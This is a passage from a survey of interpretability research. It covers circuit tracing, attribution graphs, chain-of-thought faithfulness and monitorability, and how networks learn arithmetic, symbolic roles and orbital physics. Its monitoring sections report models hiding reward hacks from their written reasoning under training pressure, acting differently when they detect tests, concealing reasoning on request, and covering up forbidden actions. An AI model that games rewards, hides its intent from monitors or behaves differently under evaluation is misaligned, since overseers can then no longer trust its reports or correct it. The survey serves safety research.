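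The circuit covers one task in one small model and leaves the feed-forward blocks unexplained, but it remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly because researchers can compare new findings with the known circuit. This familiarity is a drawback when testing AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that appears to discover the circuit may just be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main heads and cites published accounts of them, though it credits Anthropic with work done at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

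### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a more automated method in *Circuit Tracing*. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model's internal features influenced one another as it computed a particular answer. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The team first trains a readable substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, the substitute uses a large dictionary of features, but it learns to compute the blocks' outputs from their inputs instead of rebuilding a single activation. The dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features.

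For a given prompt, the researchers run the original model and record how much each head attended to each token. They hold these attention weights fixed, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers. They also add back everything the substitute gets wrong, as separate error terms. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, and the direct effect of feature s on feature t is a simple product:

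effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight combines all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The effects are linear, so they add up to t's total input, apart from the error terms and a constant.

The best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for naming a capital to activate "say Austin" features, which make the model output "Austin". Suppose, for illustration, that the Texas features have an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.5 into "say Austin", so they contribute 2.5. If the capital features add 1.5, Dallas adds 0.5 directly and the error terms add 0.5, the total is 5. Half of it comes from Texas and a tenth from the error terms, which nobody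 can interpret.

The real graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was looking up the state and, at the same time, using a simple association between the two cities.

A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it, keeping the features that contribute most to the output. Pruning removes roughly nine-tenths of the features but loses about a fifth of the explained influence. They then group similar features by hand and test the explanation on the original model, since the substitute model might reach the same answer in a different way. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". The spider-and-ant swaps with the J-lens later gave similar evidence of unstated intermediate steps in newer Claude models.

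The published graphs mostly show cases where the method worked. The team estimates that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Without the error terms, the substitute for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. Haiku's substitute left about 22% of the variation in the feed-forward blocks' outputs unexplained.

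The method also takes the attention weights as given, so the graph doesn't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. This leaves out most of what needs explaining in the sentence about Mary and John, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. Later in 2025, Anthropic published an extension to cover attention.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

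More than one circuit can pass the same tests. For GPT-2's indirect-object task, two circuits of different sizes both reproduced the score difference well. Méloux and colleagues found dozens of perfect circuits in their small exclusive-or network.

Researchers also tried the opposite approach, which starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. One such algorithm returns 1 if at least one input is 1, but not both. In the counting network, h1 is positive when at least one input is 1, and h2 is positive when both are. To test the match on the input (0, 1), a researcher changes "both" from false to true in the algorithm and gives h2 the value it has when both inputs are 1. The algorithm's answer becomes 0 and the network's output becomes −1, which agrees with the algorithm if outputs below 0.5 count as 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm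 and the network agree, and the counting network scores 100%.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network and tested only two algorithms as explanations of how it worked. They found 159 ways of matching the algorithms to the network's neurons that all scored 100%, and both algorithms had matches among them. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) take the objection further in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proving that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A complicated enough translation can therefore identify the input from the activations and run the algorithm itself, much as a powerful probe can learn a task that the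 model hasn't. In their experiments, such translations reached 100% accuracy on the indirect-object task with language models whose weights were still random.

Circuits can still be meaningful, because most studies allow only linear translations, to which the proof doesn't apply. But those studies assume that models store information linearly, which may not always be true. Sutter and colleagues also found that the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. The complexity an explanation needs is therefore informative, though researchers haven't agreed on how much to allow.

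Another reply is to compare each explanation with alternatives. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotions in a dead fish. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific rival hypotheses. For example, a method fails such a test if it finds an equally good circuit in an untrained network.

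The pragmatic reply is that an explanation only needs to predict and control the model. This can't settle what happens on kinds of input that haven't been tested, but it works well for the Dallas and Austin example. The graph correctly predicted that California features would lead to Sacramento, even if another diagram could have predicted it too.

### Whether to aim for full understanding

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that circuit research's original hope of eventually reverse-engineering whole models was misguided. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out the rare cases where safety problems often arise. If a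 short explanation did capture everything, they argue, the model could probably be much smaller.

That is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but researchers could still study a model piece by piece, as programmers do with large programs. Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence from practice is more persuasive. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the parts they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The essay recommends studying and controlling patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

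The essay's verdict that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh. For example, in Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behavior was 0%, partly because the model recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector representing that awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. But they did this without knowing the underlying circuit, which supports the essay's case for working at a higher level.

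Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which announced that their team was moving away from full reverse-engineering. One of them, Arthur Conmy, had helped find the indirect-object circuit. They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Sparse autoencoders still made large errors, self-repair made the results of interventions harder to interpret, and most techniques struggled with models that reason at length and use tools. Models had also begun to show behavior worth investigating directly, such as acting differently during tests.

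The team now starts from a safety problem and picks a measurable task that stands in for it, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. It tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still describes reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", but it holds studies of toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard because their findings may not carry over to advanced models. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

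Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team's main aim had been to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they interact, but that over the past year it has moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what drove them. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Lindsey helped invent attribution graphs, so the change comes from someone who has believed in the older approach.

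*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to DeepMind's post, objects to the new priorities. It argues that work on a model's insides takes extra resources but has to beat methods that don't need them, so the projects that survive are those that improve a score, whether or not they lead to any understanding. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader worried that the approach would steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. DeepMind answers that researchers can follow their curiosity for a limited time, but should then show that an insight predicts or changes something.

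The pragmatic case is stronger for a company about to release a model, because the company needs to know soon whether the model behaves differently during tests, and a partial explanation can be enough. But a task chosen to stand in for a known problem is less likely to reveal a problem nobody has thought of, which is the best reason for some researchers to keep pursuing a fuller account.

Some researchers have recently become more hopeful about tracing how models compute answers. Cammarata argues that if neurons are already readable, researchers can study a network directly and have AI agents run many experiments on it. Shone and Dunlap add that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to follow information through a model. Agents could make tracing circuits much faster than it was in 2025, when one graph took hours to read. They would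 also produce many more candidate explanations, so researchers would need better tests for choosing between them.

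## A model's written reasoning as an explanation

Before answering a hard question, most current chatbots write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought. It covers the whole process from question to answer in ordinary language that anyone can read in minutes, while an attribution graph can take hours. The model can draw on this text while answering, so the text can affect the answer, unlike a justification written afterward.

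In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call a model's written reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety, because people can check it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They also warn that this opportunity may be fragile.

### Two ways the text can mislead

A model's written reasoning can omit what decided its answer, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an engineering student asks a model whether her bridge design is safe and mentions that her professor thinks it is. The model writes a page about loads and materials and concludes that the design is safe. If the model would have called the design unsafe without the remark about the professor, that remark decided the answer, but the page doesn't mention it.

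The other problem is that the answer may not depend on the text. A model asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. It may have calculated the answer this way, or it may have known the product already and written the steps because worked answers in its training data have them. (Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked how it had added two numbers, described the school method of carrying the one, although its internals showed a different method.)

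Researchers can test for this by editing the text. If they change 68 to 78 and let the model continue, an answer of 418 shows that it was relying on the written steps. An answer of 408 is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the steps or corrected the mistake. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic made such edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and also compared answers with and without written reasoning. On three sets of school science questions, writing out the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers. On a set of algebra problems, it changed more than 60%.

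### Testing for omissions with a hint

The standard test for omissions adds a known influence to the question:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favors a different answer, such as "a professor thinks it's C".
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint as a reason for the answer.

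Here are some invented results for 1,000 questions with four choices each.

| Answer after the hint | Questions | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 660 | not counted |
| The hinted answer | 300 | 84 |
| One of the two other answers | 40 | not counted |

The model mentioned the hint in 84 of the 300 cases where it switched to the hinted answer, or 28%. But models sometimes change their answers by chance. This model also switched 40 times to the two answers that nobody had hinted at, or 20 times each, so about 20 of the 300 switches to the hinted answer were probably chance too. That leaves about 280 switches due to the hint, and a corrected rate of 84/280, or 30%.

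The test covers only the influence the researchers added. A model that mentioned every hint could still omit other things that affected its answers, and the rest of its reasoning could be made up.

### Early results

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran tests like this on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Biasing the prompts toward wrong answers lowered accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks by as much as 36 percentage points. The team read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

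One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. A model correctly explained that Rooney plays soccer and that the eighteen is part of a soccer field. In a biased version of the prompt, the right answer to every worked example was (A), which for this question meant "implausible". The model then changed its account of the facts to fit that answer, writing that the phrase was uncommon in soccer and probably referred to American football or golf.

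Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They used six types of hint and a correction for chance like the one above. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned them 39% of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

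Chen's team also trained models in settings where an exploit earned a high score. The models learned to use the exploit in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. All these models are now several generations old, so the rates don't describe current models, but the results show that detailed, sensible reasoning can omit the main cause of an answer.

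### When a model has to write its steps down

Korbak and colleagues set out the main argument for trusting written reasoning, which is based on the one-way flow of information through a transformer's layers. A result from the last layers can get back to the first only if the model writes a token and reads it again. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a model can do without writing anything when each step depends on the one before.

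Suppose a model has 60 layers and each step of a calculation takes five of them. The model can then do 12 steps in a row before it has to write down an intermediate result, so a calculation with 40 dependent steps requires writing one down at least three times. The limit applies to the number of steps that must happen in sequence, not the total number of steps. Adding 64 numbers takes 63 additions but only six rounds if the model adds them in pairs, because it can do all the additions in a round at once.

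If a task requires more steps than a model can do silently, the model has to write some of them out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by repeating Chen's experiment with hints that took some work to use. The models' reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hint. This probably explains much of Chen's result, since a model doesn't need written steps to copy an answer that a professor favors. It may also explain why Chen's models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which would otherwise count against the argument. The hints were no harder to use on those questions.

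One weakness of the argument is that it applies only to steps the model needs, and a motive is often not one of them. A model could write out every load calculation for the bridge and still leave out that it chose generous assumptions because of the professor's opinion.

The limit on how many steps a model can take without writing them down has recently risen a lot. The J-lens had already shown models working out an unstated middle step, such as "spider" in the question about legs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing any working, rating difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra could solve 40-minute problems, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. A student's time is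 only a rough guide to the number of dependent steps, because a model may recall some results or compute them in parallel. Even so, Astra can solve many problems without written work that earlier models would have had to work out in writing.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests the trend will continue. It found that models can solve more problems without written reasoning when initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Labs want better prediction for other reasons, so they are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning readable.

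### How much control models have over the text

A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached an answer if the model can change what it writes there on request and still answer correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures this by pairing ordinary test questions with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

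In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". It described a sunlit desk with a mug on it, then answered correctly. The answer can't have depended on that text, but the question asked for a fact, which a model can recall without writing any steps.

The necessity argument still seems to hold on harder tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra struggles to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. Both results come from tests where models were instructed to control their reasoning, so they don't show how often models do this unprompted.

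### A penalty on what the model wrote

Training can change what a model writes about its behavior without improving the behavior. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally did this in a training run, when a penalty meant to discourage reward hacks (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

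Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

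Suppose the run started with 1,000 hacks, and the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as their signs in the solutions.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks in total | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

On these assumptions, hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only a tenth. The model was cheating more, but a developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement.

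OpenAI had found something similar in 2025. When training put enough pressure on their reasoning, models learned to hide their intent in it and kept hacking, as thezvi recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. How far to trust the reasoning text therefore depends heavily on whether the lab has trained on it, and outsiders usually have to take the lab's word for that.

### Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol

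AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers often have one model watch another by reading its actions and reasoning. They therefore need to know how much a monitor can learn from the written reasoning, and the rate at which models mention hints measures this only in part. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a broader set of tests, in which one model does a task and a second reads its reasoning and answers a question about what the first model did. The question might be whether a hint changed the answer, which theorem a solution used, or whether the model cheated to make a program pass its tests. The researchers know the right answer in each case.

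The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

score = share of real cases the monitor detects × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that detects 80% of cheating programs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72. One that flags every program detects all the cheating but clears no honest ones, so it scores 0. One that guesses by coin flip scores 0.25 on average.

According to OpenAI, Astra scored below Sol at most lengths of reasoning, even though nobody had asked either model to hide anything. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was long, as the necessity argument predicts. It looked especially large at medium effort, where Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's. Comparing the models at equal length therefore understates the difference users would see at that setting.

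A few gaps remained even in long reasoning. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted the answers of Astra, a leading model from 2026, but its reasoning gave grounds that seemed unrelated to the opinion, as in the bridge problem. But Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor could sometimes learn more from the answer than from the reasoning.

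A model that is harder to monitor does not necessarily behave worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But part of the evidence for good behavior comes from monitoring, so we should trust such results less as monitoring gets weaker. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's new reasoning can partly address this problem, and doing so improved scores in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025).

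### When to rely on written reasoning

An admission of misbehavior in a model's written reasoning is usually good evidence, because a model has little reason to write that it is cheating on a test when it isn't. However, a monitor can mistake an idea the model considered and dropped for one it acted on. Reasoning that mentions no problem is stronger evidence that there was none if the model usually mentions such problems when they occur.

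Suppose that before reading the model's reasoning, we think there is a 50% chance a hint decided its answer. Suppose also that the model never mentions a hint it didn't use.

| If the hint decided the answer, the model mentions it | Chance that the hint decided it, given no mention |
|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 41% |
| 90% of the time | 9% |
| 99% of the time | 1% |

If a model mentions the hint in only 30% of the cases where it uses it, as in the invented test, we learn very little when its reasoning leaves the hint out, whereas at 99% the omission would nearly rule out that the model used it. A rate that high is realistic only if using the hint takes more steps than the model can do without writing them down, and if training hasn't discouraged the model from writing them. A developer can check the first condition by running the task with written reasoning switched off. If the model still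 succeeds, it didn't need the text, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. The check has to be repeated for each new model, as the jump from 6-minute to 40-minute problems shows.

For short questions and matters of judgment, changing the input is usually better than studying the reasoning. The student with the bridge could ask again in a new conversation, without mentioning her professor, and see whether the answer is still that the design is safe.

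## What the internals show about rules and shortcuts

The student with the bridge can test whether one remark changed one answer, but would need a new test for each new remark. In a few cases, researchers have understood enough of a network's internals to tell whether it had learned a general rule.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

The clearest case is addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

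The finished network adds by turning around a circle. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so nine is at 270° and five is at 150°. Together they make 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is two o'clock. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines two numbers using the standard identities:

- cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b
- sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

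For nine and five, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every possible answer c:

score of c = cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) · cos c + sin(a + b) · sin c

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c has the same angle as the sum. Here two o'clock scores 1, three o'clock 0.87 and eight o'clock −1.

On a clock with 113 hours, the answers on either side of the right one would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network avoids this near-tie by running the calculation at five speeds, going around the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast, and adding up the scores. At speed 14, an answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full turn. At speed 35, the same answer scores −0.99. If all five speeds count equally, the wrong answer gets about 1.4 in total, while the right answer gets 5.

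Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. Removing any one of the five speeds from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Few explanations of a network have passed such strict tests, and this one covers every possible input.

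### A rule that forms before the scores improve

Nanda's team tracked the five speeds through training and found that the network had built most of this rule well before its accuracy on new sums jumped. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its training sums and didn't use the five speeds. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, deleting the five speeds increasingly damaged its answers on the training sums, so it was switching to the rule even for sums it had already memorized. Its loss on new sums stayed flat. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related tasks, explains that noise from the memorized answers still hampered the rule. The network started getting new sums right only when the memorized answers faded, between passes 9,400 and 14,000.

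Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, seems to have driven the change, because the rule needs smaller weights than a memorized table does. The change never happened in networks trained without weight decay or something similar. There was no delay when the networks had enough training data.

A network that fails a test may therefore already contain most of the rule. But the team could follow the five speeds only because it knew the finished algorithm, and it couldn't predict from its measurements when the jump would come.

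Other networks learn the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism. It also reports that one-layer networks without attention used about half as many speeds as there are numbers, far more than transformers did. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes a network's final features to a kind of lottery among its random starting weights.

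### Ordinary addition and subtraction

Language models trained on ordinary text do arithmetic less elegantly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where feed-forward neurons in the second half of the model compute the answer.

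Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern and slightly raises the scores of some answers. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. The table combines it with two invented neurons to show how several imprecise signals can together single out the right answer, 158.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Hints in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
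| 148 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 170 | yes | no | yes | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer were enough to produce the answers, and 91% of these fitted a simple pattern the researchers had defined. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular problem hurt accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other neurons. Problems the models got wrong matched more of these neurons on average than problems they got right, but the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support.

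In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the heuristics were already the main mechanism in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. They grew gradually from there, without anything like grokking.

The format of the numbers may be partly responsible. Llama3-8B receives any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, not as the separate digits that the school method works on. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models processing one digit at a time might compute differently.

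*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a tidier mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate the sum and another to work out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range ending in 5. Haiku described this calculation as carrying the one.

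Haiku's method gives the right answer whenever its estimate is accurate to within a range of ten. Such an estimate is easy for two-digit numbers, but for six-digit numbers it would require getting nearly every digit right. The school method avoids this problem by repeating one small step for each column, so it works for numbers of any length. Haiku had therefore learned a method more general than a table of sums but less general than addition.

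### Words that stand for roles

A rule such as "the third word repeats the first" applies to any words, so a model that has learned it should represent each word's role separately from the word itself. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for such roles in Llama3-70B. The prompts gave two complete examples of a pattern and an incomplete third, such as "moss lamp moss, river coin river, sock tent". This pattern is ABA, so the answer is "sock". Under the other pattern, ABB, it would be "tent". The researchers picked the words at random, so the model couldn't rely on associations between them. It answered correctly 95% of the time.

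They found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the third word of each example with the two before it and record which role it repeats, A or B.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, use the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

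To test the first group, the team compared "moss lamp moss" with "lamp moss moss". Both end in "moss", but it has role A in one and role B in the other. Copying the heads' output from one prompt to the other shifted the model's answer toward the word with the other role, which would not have happened if the heads recorded only the word. Removing the most important heads of any of the three groups soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. In a control test, the team had to remove almost all of the model's heads to have the same effect.

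The roles weren't fully abstract, because the first two groups also kept some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. It could also explain part of the uneven results on reworded problems, although nobody has traced those errors to these heads. A pattern with two possible answers also tests only a very small part of abstract reasoning.

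### Training data that make a network learn roles

A November 2026 follow-up by Li and Webb, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, examined when such roles develop. They trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. For each pattern, they computed a network's average activations at the third word, then swapped one average for the other while the network processed a new prompt. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the answer that the other pattern requires. A high rate means that the network's representation of the role is independent of the word and affects the answer.

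| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 examples or more | 100% |
| 100 words, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 patterns | 95% |
| Every word can have either role | 98% |
| Every word always has the same role | near 0% |

The networks in the last row could take a shortcut. If "moss" is always an A, a network can learn that instead of comparing words. These networks scored close to 100% on ordinary test prompts. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks trained on only 100 words failed, because what they had learned about each word now led to the wrong answer. Networks with larger vocabularies passed even the reversed test, perhaps because thousands of separate facts are harder to learn than one comparison.

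The network's design mattered much less than the data. A plain network with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as long to train. This counts against an old argument in cognitive science that a system needs built-in machinery for symbols to reason abstractly. However, Li and Webb's networks developed only the first of the three stages in Llama3-70B and applied the pattern differently.

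### Orbits without gravity

Predicting planetary motion is a more demanding test, because a model can predict planets' paths well without having learned what moves them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions nearly perfectly, even for systems that were not in its training data.

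The team then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to m₁·m₂/r², where the m's are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A model that already represents these quantities should need only a few examples to learn this, but this model's predictions were poor. The researchers used software to search for a formula that fit the predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The software found Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was feasible.

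Models trained on the board game Othello showed the same kind of gap. They almost always chose legal moves, but when the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong. The incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Training only required the model to continue games legally, so it did little to teach the model to tell such boards apart.

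The team also tested three commercial models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The models weren't told that these numbers were forces. Most results were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now several generations old.

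### Kepler's rule or Newton's

The orbit model may have failed for more ordinary reasons. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point to how its data was encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the model has no information about which bins are close together, so it has to learn how they are arranged in space before it can measure distances. Liu's team found that the trained model had learned this arrangement only roughly.

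Liu and colleagues trained new models on plain numbers and varied how many past positions the models could use. They then used a linear probe to measure how well each model's activations represented two sets of quantities, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. With two, it can't see enough of the curve and has to work out how the planet accelerates:

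next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · (time step)²

The models with more positions also predicted orbits more accurately. Kepler's ellipses are a general rule too, so a model that hasn't learned Newton's law may still have learned more than a patchwork. But Kepler's ellipses don't describe the orbit of a planet around two stars, which Newton's law still covers.

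Liu's result only partly addresses Vafa's. All the planets in Liu's main experiment orbited a star of the same mass, but the stars in Vafa's data varied in mass. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls on it, so the two-position remedy wouldn't work on Vafa's data unchanged. Liu and colleagues also speculate, without claiming to have shown, that the Newtonian models would do better in unfamiliar situations.

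### The same picture from two different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues suspect that patchworks are normal in deep learning. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to split one concept into several mechanisms (fracture) and to mix concepts that should be independent (entanglement). They compare the result to software in which a programmer has copied the same function into many files, so fixing an error in one copy leaves it in all the others.

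Kumar and colleagues' main example is a network that draws a skull by taking the position of each pixel and returning its color. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favorites from 15 variations. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a second network to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but the bred network represents the skull's symmetry from its early layers on, while the trained one produces the symmetry only in its last layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can widen the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the picture.

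This shows that a network can produce a perfect output without being orderly inside. It is weaker evidence that gradient descent caused the disorder. Picbreeder's users kept choosing pictures whose variations looked good, which favored networks in which small changes have sensible effects. The second network trained on a single picture, with the right color given for every pixel, and gained nothing from representing the symmetry. Li and Webb's results suggest that more varied training would have helped.

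Kumar and colleagues also address the objection that the trained network might look orderly if they combined its neurons differently. The disorder remained when they tried one such combination and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

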